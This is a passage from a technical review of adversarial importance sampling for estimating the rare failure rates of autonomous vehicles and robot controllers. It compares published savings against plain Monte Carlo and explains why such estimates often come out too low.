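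Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, define the score as

criticality of a manoeuvre = its probability in normal traffic × the estimated chance that it causes a crash

A vehicle's criticality is the sum of the criticalities of all its possible manoeuvres. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary. If every total is zero, no vehicle interferes.

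Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard with probability 1 in 1,000 and moderately with probability 1 in 50. Hard braking would cause a crash 2 percent of the time, moderate braking would cause one once in 2,000 times, and the vehicle's other manoeuvres are harmless. Multiplying each manoeuvre's probability by its crash chance gives criticalities of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for hard braking and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for moderate braking. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of two thirds and one third. This is the ideal rule, except that it uses an estimated crash chance instead of the true one.

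Because that estimate may be wrong, the adversary takes a weighted average of these probabilities and the natural ones, much like the mixture that Lipkis and Agogino use. With equal weights, the vehicle brakes hard about a third of the time.

Limiting the adversary to one vehicle at a time keeps the weights manageable. Changing the behaviour of a vehicle that has no influence on the outcome only adds scatter to the weights. If each irrelevant change raises the average weight of a failure by 1 percent, 1,000 of them multiply the number of rollouts needed by about 21,000. The 2021 paper proves that importance sampling can avoid this growth when only a few variables matter and the others keep their usual distributions. In support, it cites official US data for 2018, in which crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 percent of fatal injuries.

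The evaluator treats the car under test as a black box and has hardly seen it crash, so the estimated crash chance has to come from a stand-in for the car. Liu and colleagues use a calibrated model of human driving. Another option is to build the stand-in from test results for an earlier version of the car.

A stand-in that crashes too easily wastes tests on manoeuvres that the real car can handle, while one that drives too well gives some dangerous manoeuvres a criticality of zero, so the adversary seldom produces them. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second problem in simulated overtaking. When they tested a car with a normal driving style using a stand-in that drove more conservatively, the estimate failed to converge to the crash rate from plain simulation.

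They fixed this by averaging three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, and the estimates then converged to the correct crash rate for all three cars tested. Because an average doesn't fit any particular car well, they also adjusted each stand-in's share to the car under test. Their algorithm starts runs in dangerous situations and concentrates on manoeuvres where the car's crash chance, as learned so far, differs most from the stand-ins' prediction. A least-squares fit then finds the shares that best match what the algorithm has learned. One car was identical to the normal stand-in, which received a share of 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. The adjustment took 35,000 to 49,000 tests per car and reduced the number needed for the estimate by 22 to 38 percent, or 400,000 to 2 million tests.

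This adjustment cannot reveal a danger that all the stand-ins miss, because the learned crash probabilities start at zero and the algorithm updates them only in situations that at least one stand-in marks as critical. Yang and colleagues state this restriction as a condition of their convergence proof and advise choosing stand-ins varied enough to cover the critical situations of many kinds of car.

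### Discarding the moments that cannot matter

When a drive ends in a crash, very few of its moments contributed to the crash. In their later work on highway testing, Feng and colleagues trained the adversary only on those moments, an approach they call dense reinforcement learning. They demonstrated it by making an automated car crash as often as possible, a simpler task than estimating its crash rate. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car, choosing one of 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle every tenth of a second, and received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. The network made no progress when trained on all the data, but it learned to cause crashes when they discarded 99.3 percent of the steps, including every step of 80.5 percent of the rollouts.

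A state is uncritical if the expected reward from it is the same whichever manoeuvre the adversary chooses. The training data omit these states and connect each critical state directly to the next, although the simulation still runs every step. In one of the crashes, a vehicle cut in from the right and forced the car to brake. This left an opening for another vehicle behind, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the crash. The 28 steps in between were uncritical, so in the edited decision process the lane change immediately follows the cut-in. The penalty or reward at the end of the run then passes back through far fewer steps to reach the manoeuvre that set off the crash.

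Discarding uncritical states does not change the average direction of training. For a disturbance x in state s, the policy gradient adds up terms of the form

R ∇ log q(x|s)

where R is the estimated future reward. In an uncritical state, the expected value of R is some constant c for every x. The average of the term is therefore

c Σ q(x|s) ∇ log q(x|s) = c Σ ∇q(x|s) = 0

because the probabilities q(x|s) always add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero. An uncritical state contributes only noise.

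Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate keeps the same average and that its variance cannot increase. If the squared size of a gradient term does not depend on whether the state is critical, the variance falls to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is the share of states that are critical. With ρ at 0.7 percent, this reduces the variance as much as averaging over about 143 times as much data would.

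They argue that the extra condition holds early in training, when the network's outputs are still random. It becomes less plausible later, because the dangerous states then tend to have the larger gradient terms, so discarding the others removes less of the variance. The early phase matters most because ordinary training got stuck there. A safe rollout earns no reward, so its steps would add no noise if training used only the final outcome. They do add noise because the training algorithm also relies on a network's predictions of future reward, which start out random and carry almost no information while crashes are rare.

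The benefit does not depend on discarding whole rollouts. In the highway crash-rate tests, the share of rollouts without a critical state fell from about 96 percent for 400-metre drives on two lanes to 9 percent for 25-kilometre drives on three lanes, but the share of discarded steps stayed above 99.7 percent throughout.

The evaluator cannot determine exactly whether a state is critical, because that would require knowing the expected reward of every manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues instead use a measure of criticality meant to overestimate the chance of a crash within a short period, such as one second. Overestimating is safer because marking a harmless state as critical only adds some noise, whereas missing a critical state removes it from the training data, so the adversary never learns what to do there. A one-second horizon particularly risks missing manoeuvres that look harmless at the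 time but leave the car with no escape several seconds later.

### Starting with stronger disturbances

The evaluator can also produce the first failures by making the disturbances vary more widely than normal. Accelerated Policy Evaluation, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, has to encounter a failure before it can distinguish dangerous steps from safe ones. They tested its basic version in a small grid world where the adversary moved a block of lava. The agent failed about four times in 1,000 runs, often enough for failures to appear without widening the disturbances. When the failure rate is around one in a million, starting with a wider distribution of disturbances can produce the failures the algorithm needs.

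Suppose a gust's strength follows a normal distribution, and a drone crashes if a gust is more than four standard deviations above the mean. About one gust in 32,000 is that strong. If the evaluator samples gusts with twice the standard deviation, about one in 44 causes a crash. The importance weights correct for the change, so the adversary can learn from these crashes and gradually narrow its disturbances to the ones that cause them.

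The wide distribution should serve only as a starting point, because widening disturbances that don't affect the outcome makes the weights vary more. Doubling the standard deviation of one such disturbance multiplies the number of rollouts needed for the estimate by 1.51. Doubling it for 20 of them multiplies the number by about 3,900, which more than cancels the benefit of frequent crashes. Widening also does little to reveal failures that need an unusual sequence of ordinary disturbances, such as a series of light pushes that happens to match a robot's natural sway.

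## How many runs does an adversary save in practice?

Three studies of simulated driving and robot control compared a trained adversary with plain Monte Carlo and published enough detail to check the result. Plain Monte Carlo needed 15 to 2,400 times as many rollouts as the adversary. But the studies used different standards of precision, and only Xu and colleagues counted the rollouts used to train the adversary, so the savings in the table are not directly comparable.

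| Test | Failure probability | Precision | Plain Monte Carlo rollouts | Rollouts with the adversary | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car (Uesato and colleagues) | about 1 in 1,000 | within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 15 times |
| Humanoid (Uesato and colleagues) | 1 in 110,000 | within a factor of 3, 95% of the time | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Grid world (Xu and colleagues) | 1 in 250 | the estimate has stopped moving | 19,306 | 552 | 35 times |
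| Left turn at a junction (Xu and colleagues) | 1.7 in a million | different for each method | 1.76 million | about 1,000 | 1,760 times |
| Two-lane highway (Feng and colleagues) | 1.58 in 10 million | 30% relative half-width | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Roundabout (Feng and colleagues) | about 3.4 in a million | 30% relative half-width | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

### Why estimating saves less than searching

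Uesato and colleagues measured two savings, the larger of which was in finding a single failure. They trained five policies for each task. In the median case, the adversary found a crash in the driving task after 5 rollouts, compared with 1,000 for plain Monte Carlo, and a fall in the humanoid task after 33, compared with 110,000. The median saving across the five policies was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

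The savings for estimating p were 15-fold and 34-fold. To measure them, the researchers ran each estimator many times and counted how often it missed the reference value by more than a factor of three. They also tried stricter and looser factors, and the adversary did much better with all of them.

Most of the difference arises because the adversary needs many more rollouts to estimate p than to find a first fall. On the humanoid, its total rises from 33 rollouts to 15,000, a factor of about 450. Plain Monte Carlo goes from 110,000 to 510,000, a factor of only about five, because the estimate only has to be within a factor of three of p. If an evaluator runs enough rollouts to expect 4.7 falls, the chance of seeing fewer than two, or so many that the estimate is three times too high, is only about 5 percent.

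The search adversary draws 10,000 poses from the nominal distribution, rates them all with its failure predictor and runs only the worst. Drawing more poses reduces the number of rollouts the search needs, from a median of 173 with 1,000 poses to 33 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000. An estimator has to be less selective, because falls from ordinary poses count towards p and it must run some of those poses too.

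When the adversary controls only the start of a run, the saving on the estimate can hardly exceed the saving on the search. Let V be the failure probability from a given starting condition and V_max its highest value. A search that always uses the most dangerous condition takes 1/V_max rollouts on average instead of 1/p, so it saves a factor of V_max/p. For the estimate, let A be the average of √V over the nominal distribution. The lowest possible average square of a single result is A², as shown earlier, and for plain Monte Carlo it is p. The saving is therefore about p/A². Since V is √V times √V, it is at most √V_max times √V, and averaging both sides gives p ≤ √V_max × A. Squaring and rearranging gives

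p/A² ≤ V_max/p

(This omits the p² term in both variances, which matters only if the most dangerous condition makes failure nearly certain.) The two savings are equal only when all failures come from equally dangerous conditions.

In the earlier example, where one pose in 1,000 is awkward, running only awkward poses reduces the number of rollouts needed to find a fall from about 9,100 to 10, a factor of 909. For estimating the failure probability p, the best possible choice of poses reduces the number of rollouts by only a factor of 9.

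### Choosing among 50 policies

A developer may only want to know which of several policies is the most reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy, always picking the one with the lowest estimated risk so far and breaking ties at random. The version they picked using the adversary was more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo had still not identified the best versions after 500,000 rollouts. Divided equally among the 50 versions, those rollouts come to 10,000 each, and a policy that falls once in 110,000 rollouts has only a 9 percent chance of falling at least once in 10,000.

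An adversary suits this task because it only has to expose the weak versions of the policy, which fail quickly under adversarial conditions. The predictor also takes a description of the policy as input, so the researchers could train it once and use it for all 50 versions.

Checking the result took far more computation than obtaining it. The researchers ran each version another 160,000 times with plain Monte Carlo. These 8 million rollouts took 231 days of processor time. Even then, a version that falls once in 110,000 rollouts would have fallen only once or twice, so the reference ranking of the best versions is rough. Two versions never fell, and the researchers assigned them a failure probability of 1 in 160,000, which probably understates the adversary's advantage. The reference runs also showed that reliability went up and down during training, so choosing the last version would have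 been a poor strategy.

### A saving that depends on the stopping rule

In the grid world with the moving lava, Xu and colleagues stopped each method once its estimate had moved by less than 1 percent over the last 2,000 time steps. Plain Monte Carlo took 19,306 rollouts and the adversarial method took 552, which is 35 times fewer. The adversarial method used only about nine times fewer time steps (8,884 compared with 78,300), because a rollout lasted about 16 steps with the adversary and 4 without it, presumably because an agent that cannot reach its goal keeps moving for longer. If computing time matters most, the ninefold reduction is the better figure.

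The stopping rule has the opposite effect on the comparison. It measures whether the estimate is still changing, not how close it is to the truth. At a failure rate of 4 in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo had produced about 77 failures when it stopped, which gives a relative error of 11 percent, and its estimates scattered by about that much. The adversary's estimates scattered by 4 to 6 percent. To match them, plain Monte Carlo would have needed between 2.5 and 9 times as many rollouts again, depending on where the lava started.

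The comparison for the left turn at the junction has a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues report that their algorithm converged within 3,000 time steps, or about 1,000 rollouts, and that plain Monte Carlo may need 1,762,193 rollouts. They calculated the second number as log 0.05 divided by log(1 − p), where p is the crash probability. That many rollouts gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash, but it is too few to estimate p accurately. Plain Monte Carlo would need 59 million rollouts to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

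The adversary's estimate was also imprecise. The table shows the results for this junction, in crashes per million runs, over five repetitions with different random seeds. Two of the methods divide positions, speeds and disturbances into a grid.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.70 | | |
| Accelerated Policy Evaluation | 2.78 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
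| The same algorithm on a grid | 2,449 | 149 | 2,452 |
| Cross-entropy method on a grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.70 |
| Plain Monte Carlo, 3,000 time steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.70 |

The standard deviation of the estimates is 1.7 times the true value. The average estimate over five repetitions is 64 percent too high, but its standard error is 1.29, so this could easily be chance. An evaluator normally runs the algorithm only once, so their estimate could be far from the true value.

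Plain Monte Carlo needs about 205,000 rollouts to reach the same standard deviation, so the saving on that basis is about 200-fold instead of 1,760-fold. This is still large, but such an imprecise estimate has little practical value. In seven cases out of ten, 205,000 plain rollouts would contain no crash.

The failure rate under the trained adversary does not show how accurate the estimate is. The cars crashed in 75 percent of rollouts with that adversary, 441,000 times as often as under normal conditions. If all crashes had equal weights, 1,000 rollouts at that rate would give a relative error of about 2 percent. The actual error was 170 percent, partly because the adversary was still learning during those rollouts and partly because the algorithm reports a learned value instead of a weighted average.

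### Why an estimate of zero scores so well

In the last column of the table, the two methods that estimated zero have the lowest error at the junction. Xu and colleagues label this column mean squared error, although their formula takes the square root. They acknowledge that their algorithm has the smallest bias but not the smallest error, and warn that a method that underestimates a rare risk can look precise and lead someone to deploy an unsafe policy.

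The fault lies in the measure. An evaluator who does no testing and always answers zero has a mean squared error of exactly p². Plain Monte Carlo with N rollouts is unbiased, so its mean squared error is its variance, p(1 − p)/N. This is smaller than p² only if

N > (1 − p)/p

At the junction, that means 588,000 rollouts. With fewer, an evaluator who reports the observed failure rate scores worse than one who reports zero without running any rollouts. The same is true of any unbiased estimator with a relative error above 100 percent.

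Mean squared error behaves this way because an estimate can be too low by at most p but too high by far more. An estimate of ten times the true risk is off by 9p, so its squared error is 81 times that of an estimate of zero, even though reporting zero is the more dangerous mistake. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring error as a factor, since zero is never within a factor of three of a positive number.

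The results for two easier tests do not support the claimed savings either. In LunarLander, the spacecraft test, 1.3 landings in 1,000 fail. Xu and colleagues write that their algorithm has a lower variance than plain Monte Carlo here, but in their table the algorithm's standard deviation is 1.28 in 1,000 and plain Monte Carlo's is 0.42 in 1,000. Plain Monte Carlo reaches a standard deviation of 1.28 in 1,000 after about 800 rollouts, so the adversary saved rollouts only if it used fewer. Two other entries for this test do not satisfy the formula that connects bias, standard deviation and error, so at least one number in each is wrong.

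In an easier version of the junction, where about 6 percent of runs crash, the standard deviation of the algorithm's estimates is again about as large as the crash probability. The grid version's estimates vary less than a tenth as much, although the paper's text states the opposite. Of the three tasks, only the grid world provides solid evidence that the adversary saves runs, and its failures are common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure in 20,000 short runs.

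### The highway and the roundabout

Feng and colleagues end a test when the relative half-width reaches 0.3. The relative half-width h is the half-width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. It equals z times the relative error, where z depends on the confidence level, so plain Monte Carlo needs

N = z²(1 − p)/(p h²)

The earlier check suggested that the baseline of 190 million tests was calculated at 90 percent confidence (z = 1.645), the same level as the shaded bands in the paper's graphs. At 95 percent (z = 1.96), plain Monte Carlo would need 270 million tests. The target corresponds to a relative error of 18 percent.

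With the adversary, reaching the same precision took 91,000 tests on average. This average comes from bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from tests already run and counting how many tests each sample needed to reach that precision. Bootstrapping shows how much the count varies by chance for one trained adversary, but not how much it might vary if someone trained the adversary again.

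The adversary raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.21 in 1,000, a factor of about 20,000, but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,000. With the adversary, the car crashes about 290 times in 91,000 tests. Plain Monte Carlo needs only 30 crashes to reach the same precision, because its crashes all have the same weight. If the adversary's crashes had equal weights, about 9,300 tests would be enough.

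For the other highway settings, Feng and colleagues calculated the number of plain tests from the formula. The table shows some of their results, along with the total distance driven against the adversary.

| Drive | Plain tests | Tests with the adversary | Saving | Distance with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times | 36,000 km |
| 400 m, three lanes | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 18,000 km |
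| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 45,000 km |

The 25-kilometre drive needs the fewest tests but the largest total distance of the four, because each test is more than 60 times as long as a 400-metre drive. The saving also falls to less than half. A longer drive gives the adversary more chances to interfere, and each one multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the weights of the crashes probably vary more. With plain Monte Carlo, the distance on three lanes is about 40 million kilometres for both the shortest and the longest drive, since the crash rate per kilometre stays roughly the same.

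The roundabout copies a real, busy four-arm roundabout in Germany. Plain Monte Carlo would need 8.91 million tests to reach the 30 percent target at 90 percent confidence, which implies a crash rate of about 3.4 in a million. The adversary needed 3,760 tests, or 2,370 times fewer. This result is better evidence for the method than another highway test would be, because cars at a roundabout approach from several directions and have to yield to one another.

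### Adding the cost of training

Most of these savings are calculated from the final tests alone and leave out the training of the adversary. How much that matters depends on where the adversary's training data come from.

Uesato and colleagues used data already collected during the policies' own training, so they needed no extra rollouts to train the failure predictor. The adversary saved less computing time than rollouts. Finding a fall took 77 hours with plain Monte Carlo and 6 minutes with the adversary, a 770-fold saving in time, while the saving in rollouts was 3,100-fold. Each adversarial rollout took longer, presumably because the network first had to rate 10,000 poses. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor reduces the time saving to 61-fold. For driving, including 5 minutes of training reduces it to 27-fold.

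Training the predictor reduces the saving much less when estimating p, because the estimate itself takes longer. At the speed of the plain search, 15,000 humanoid rollouts take about 10 hours and 510,000 take about 15 days. Including training time, the saving falls from 34-fold to about 31-fold, before counting the time spent rating poses.

An outside evaluator may not have the training records. The humanoid predictor learned from 200,000 rollouts and the driving predictor from 150,000. If the evaluator must generate these rollouts by running old versions of the policy, the humanoid estimate takes 215,000 rollouts instead of 510,000, a 2.4-fold saving. The driving estimate takes about 151,000, nearly 14 times as many as plain Monte Carlo. A smaller training set might have been enough for driving, but with a policy that crashes once in 1,000 runs, the predictor could hardly have saved more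 rollouts than its training used.

The overall saving also depends on the target precision. If the ratio between the two variances stays the same, a stricter target multiplies both test counts by the same number but leaves the number of training rollouts unchanged. For a relative error of 10 percent on the humanoid, plain Monte Carlo needs 11 million rollouts. With the same 34-fold saving in testing, the adversary would need about 320,000, plus 200,000 to produce the training data, so the overall saving would be 21-fold instead of 2.4-fold.

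The highway adversary of Feng and colleagues had to generate its own training data, and each round of training used 60,000 time steps. Their method keeps only the critical steps, which are about 0.22 percent of all steps on the two-lane highway. If the 60,000 are all critical steps, the simulator had to run about 27 million steps per round. A 400-metre drive at 30 metres per second lasts about 133 steps, so on these assumptions one round simulates about 200,000 drives, more than twice the 91,000 in the test. As an illustration, if training took 100 rounds, it would simulate about 20 million drives, and the saving would be ninefold instead of 2,100-fold.

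Reusing the adversary can recover most of the lost saving. When Feng and colleagues tested a second car model, the adversary trained on the first still cut the number of tests about 1,000-fold. If a developer tested ten versions of a car with the same adversary and each needed 91,000 tests, the illustrative total would rise from 20 million drives to only 21 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.9 billion, about 90 times as many. A developer who changes the software every week therefore benefits much more than a regulator who tests one car once, as long as the changes don't introduce new kinds of crash.

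Plain Monte Carlo runs done to get a reference value should not count toward the runs an adversary needs, because nobody using an adversary in practice would do them. But the number of plain runs limits how well a study can check its adversary's estimate. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain tests, in which about 37 crashes would be expected, so their reference value has a relative error of about 16 percent. They also ran 3.15 million tests with the adversary. If the weights behaved as they did in the shorter tests, that was enough for a relative error of about 3 percent, which makes the adversary's estimate more precise than the reference value. The two estimates agreed, but the comparison could not have revealed a bias of 10 percent. It is even weaker for individual types of crash, because the 37 or so crashes are divided among them.

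### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The three sets of results date from 2018, 2021 and 2023. The times depend on the speed of the computer, but the ratios between rollout counts do not. Developers now test much larger systems than a network that keeps a humanoid standing. Recent studies apply adversarial estimation to these larger systems, but few of them repeat the comparison with plain Monte Carlo.

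Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated town with an adversary of the kind used on the highway. In October 2026 they reported 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The system crashes so often that measuring its crash rate doesn't require much acceleration. Plain Monte Carlo would reach a 30 percent relative half-width after about 10,000 simulated miles, compared with 10 million for a car that crashed as rarely as a human driver.

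Running a complete driving system in simulation is slow, so even a modest saving is worthwhile. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator behind these tests, reports an earlier evaluation of Autoware's planning software. About 6,000 rollouts took 936 hours on several cloud servers with 36 processor cores each. That is more than 9 minutes per rollout, compared with 2.5 seconds for the humanoid, and at the same pace a million rollouts would take 18 years. Such slow rollouts make the number used for training more important relative to the time spent updating the adversary's network.

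Two other papers do include plain Monte Carlo, but neither measures the saving for a rare failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests a car that has to brake behind another one. Results based on importance sampling quickly approached the true failure probability, while limits calculated from plain samples varied widely. The reference value is excellent because it comes from 100 million samples, but at 0.845 percent the failure is common enough for plain Monte Carlo to measure its probability to within 10 percent in about 12,000 runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial driving planner that seldom fails. It compares adaptive stress testing and the diffusion-based algorithm DiFS with plain Monte Carlo as ways of finding failures. DiFS consistently found failures about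 as likely as those in ordinary simulation, which helps with debugging but doesn't estimate how often the planner fails.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* reports importance-sampled failure rates for robots, but no plain Monte Carlo baseline. It estimates from 119,990 rollouts that the walking robot Go2 fails 3.58 times in 10,000 runs. The same number of plain rollouts would contain about 43 failures and give a relative error of about 15 percent, so plain Monte Carlo would have been a practical alternative at this failure rate.

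The same study used importance sampling on a physical robot arm that has to put a banana on a plate. Each policy got 50 trials, with the banana placed more often in positions where a network predicted that failure was more likely. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.15 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6.22 to 16.72 percent. Plain sampling would need about 140 trials, or 2.8 times as many, for an interval of the same width. For the other four policies, it would need between 1.3 and 3.9 times as many. These ratios are rough because an interval based on 50 trials with only a few failures is itself uncertain.

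## Why do these estimates tend to come out too low?

Importance weights are never negative, so an estimate can fall below the true failure probability p by at most p, but a single failure with a large weight can push it far above p. If such failures are rare, most tests miss them and give estimates that are too low, while a few give estimates that are much too high. The estimator is still unbiased because its average over many tests is p, whereas repeating the tests would not remove a bias. But an evaluator who runs only one test can be misled just as badly by an unbiased estimator that is usually too low.

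### An adversary that is too aggressive

Suppose the adversary for the ten-step controller produces a gust with probability 0.95 at every step. The controller then fails in 99.99 percent of rollouts. A typical test of 100 rollouts contains 60 failures with ten gusts, 32 with nine, 7 with eight and one with seven. Failures with exactly six gusts account for 94 percent of p. Under this adversary, they occur only once in 1,036 rollouts, so 91 percent of tests contain none.

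| Failures among the 100 rollouts | Share of tests | Estimate of p | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with six or seven gusts | 32% | about 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 390 times too low |
| None with six, one with seven | 34% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 17 times too low |
| None with six, two with seven | 18% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 times too low |
| None with six, three or more with seven | 8% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ or more | up to 6 times too low |
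| At least one with six | 9% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ or more | at least 10 times too high |

The estimate is more than five times too low in 89 percent of tests, and practically never within a factor of two of p.

A six-gust failure has a weight of 0.143, or 972 times p. One such failure adds 0.143/N to the estimate from N rollouts, which exceeds p if N is below 972. A test with fewer rollouts than that therefore gives an estimate that is too low if no six-gust failure occurs and too high if one does. When the gust probability is 0.6, the same failure has a weight of only 3.7 times p, and a few dozen rollouts give an estimate of the right size.

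Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, found that, in general, the number of rollouts has to reach roughly exp(D), where D is the divergence D(q*‖q) between the zero-variance distribution q* and the adversary q. For the adversary with gust probability 0.95, that is about 700 rollouts. Below this threshold, the test either produces no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event contained in the failure event. Here the smaller event is seven or more gusts, which has a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the median estimate from 100 rollouts is 8.7 × 10⁻⁶. Choi and Glynn warn that the variance calculated from such a test can look acceptable because the failures with huge weights have not appeared.

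This adversary is still better than plain Monte Carlo if the evaluator can run a long test. It needs 91,100 rollouts to reach a relative error of 10 percent, compared with 680,600 for plain Monte Carlo and 252 for the adversary with gust probability 0.6. But nearly every rollout fails, which makes a short test look sufficient when it is not.

### How training can make an adversary too aggressive

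Feng and colleagues saw this happen on their simulated highway when they replaced their usual fixed sampling rule with on-policy training, in which the adversary learns from its own drives. In later tests, this adversary underestimated the car's crash rate, even though the crash rate in its drives had risen significantly during training, an apparent sign of progress. The estimate from the adversary trained with the fixed rule agreed with plain simulation.

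The gust example shows how this can happen. Training tries to minimise the average square of a single result, f(x)w(x)². The true average is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ at a gust probability of 0.6 and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ at 0.95, which is 260 times worse. But a batch of 100 rollouts at 0.95 usually contains no six-gust failures, and its average is then typically about 7 × 10⁻⁹. This is 11 times lower than the true average at 0.6, so the more aggressive adversary looks better. Updates based on such batches push the adversary to be more aggressive, and it then produces even fewer of the failures that would raise the average.

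Sampling rollouts with a fixed gust probability of 0.3 prevents this. Six-gust failures then make up 3.7 percent of rollouts, so a batch of 100 normally contains three or four. Each of these failures gives the adversary with gust probability 0.95 a penalty of 535 millionths, compared with 2.1 millionths for the adversary with gust probability 0.6.

### Missing a failure mode

An estimate also comes out too low when the adversary concentrates on one way of failing and neglects another. *Towards zero variance estimators for rare event probabilities* (2011) gives an example with 100 independent normal variables, each with mean 0.05 and variance 1, where the event is that their average goes above 0.28 or below −0.28. A standard proposal raises the mean of every variable so that averages above 0.28 become common. From 1,000 runs, it estimated the probability of the event as 0.01074, almost exactly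 the probability of going above 0.28 alone, when the true total is 0.01121.

The proposal can produce averages on the lower side, so it satisfies the support condition and the estimator is unbiased, although the paper calls this shortfall a bias. If the proposal shifts the mean to 0.28, the lower side comes up about once in 93 million runs, with an average weight of 45,000. Those rare results make the variance about 2,800 times larger than that of plain Monte Carlo. For a test of 1,000 runs, the shifted proposal is still clearly better, because its estimates usually fall within about 10 percent of the truth, while plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of 30 percent. Choi and Glynn use a similar two-sided event to argue that the better estimator depends on the number of runs available, and that choosing by variance alone can lead to the wrong one. The shortfall here is only 4 percent because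 the neglected side is so unlikely, but it would be half of p if both sides were equally likely.

The pendulum experiment of Corso and colleagues is one such case, since the pendulum can fall left or right. A fixed rule, rather than a trained network, balances it for 20 steps of 0.05 seconds while random torques push it. The failure probability is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ in the version with five possible torques and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ in the version where the torque varies continuously. Each method had 50,000 rollouts, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the reference value, with the standard deviation over the ten tests.

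| Method | Proposals | Five torques | Continuous torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | none | −45 ± 106 | +43 ± 120 |
| Cross-entropy method that ignores the state | 1 | −51 ± 14 | −52 ± 5 |
| | 2 | −62 ± 37 | −25 ± 21 |
| | 4 | −50 ± 29 | −5 ± 48 |
| Policy gradient | 1 | +13 ± 29 | −51 ± 2 |
| | 2 | +18 ± 15 | −4 ± 12 |
| | 4 | +11 ± 5 | +2 ± 27 |
| Value-based | 1 | −30 ± 41 | −56 ± 33 |
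| | 2 | +6 ± 44 | −19 ± 31 |
| | 4 | +27 ± 37 | −20 ± 37 |

With continuous torques, a single policy-gradient proposal tended to find only one of the two ways to fall, and its estimates were about half of the true probability. The ten estimates differed by only about 2 percentage points, so repeating the test would have reassured an evaluator. Using two proposals, one specialised in each direction, reduced the average error to 4 percent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 3.5 million rollouts, 70 times as many, for the same spread of 12 percent.

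A single proposal distribution was enough to avoid the underestimate when there were only five torques to choose from. This is probably because the network assigns a separate probability to each torque, so it can favour strong pushes in both directions, which the Gaussian used for continuous torques cannot do.

Corso and colleagues call the average error an empirical bias. However, a Gaussian gives every torque some probability, so the single proposal could in principle have produced falls in both directions. With enough repetitions, a few huge weights should have raised the average to p, but ten repetitions were far too few.

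The reference values are uncertain too. They come from 5 million plain rollouts, which would contain about 127 failures with five torques and 98 with continuous ones, giving relative errors of 9 and 10 percent. This uncertainty matters most for the four policy-gradient proposals with five torques. Their estimates averaged 11 percent above the reference value, with a standard error under 2 percent, so chance in the estimates cannot explain the difference. A reference value about 10 percent too low would explain it. Errors of this size are far too small to explain the halved estimates.

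The cross-entropy method's estimates were too low in every setting. Corso and colleagues suggest another cause besides missed falls. The method ignores the pendulum's state, so it may need a very wide range of torques to produce failures, and many of those failures then have tiny weights, as with the overly aggressive gusts.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at a junction where about 6 percent of ordinary runs end in a crash. Their own adversary caused crashes in 44 percent of runs. Their version of the cross-entropy method caused them even more often, but still estimated the crash probability as almost zero. They suspect that this method explored too little and covered only some of the failure modes.

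### Combining several proposals

With two proposals, the evaluator has to decide how to weight a left fall that came from the specialist in right falls. Suppose each kind of fall has a nominal probability of 10⁻⁵, and each specialist produces its own kind in 90 percent of rollouts and the other kind once in a million. If the evaluator divides by the probability under the proposal that produced the rollout, that left fall has a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶, or 10. In a test of 2,000 rollouts, it adds 0.005 to the estimate, which is 250 times p.

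Multiple importance sampling, in the form that Corso and colleagues use, divides by the average probability over all M proposals instead:

w(x) = p₀(x) / [(q₁(x) + … + q_M(x))/M]

The stray left fall now has the same weight as any other left fall, about 2 × 10⁻⁵, because the left specialist makes such falls common. If each proposal supplies the same number of rollouts, the pooled rollouts follow exactly the average distribution in the denominator, so the estimate stays unbiased. However, the evaluator has to compute the probability of each rollout under every proposal. Corso and colleagues cite a proof that this weighting has a lower variance than weighting each rollout using only the proposal that generated it.

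Averaging across proposals only helps if each failure mode is covered by at least one proposal. The cross-entropy method with five torques did no better with two proposals than with one.

### Long rollouts

The spread of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of a rollout. Under the adversary, the ratio p₀/q at each step averages 1, so its square averages at least 1. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a rollout is the product of these per-step averages. With an average of 1.05 per step, 200 steps give 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the adversary's changes at these steps don't affect whether the policy fails, they multiply the number of rollouts needed by about the same factor.

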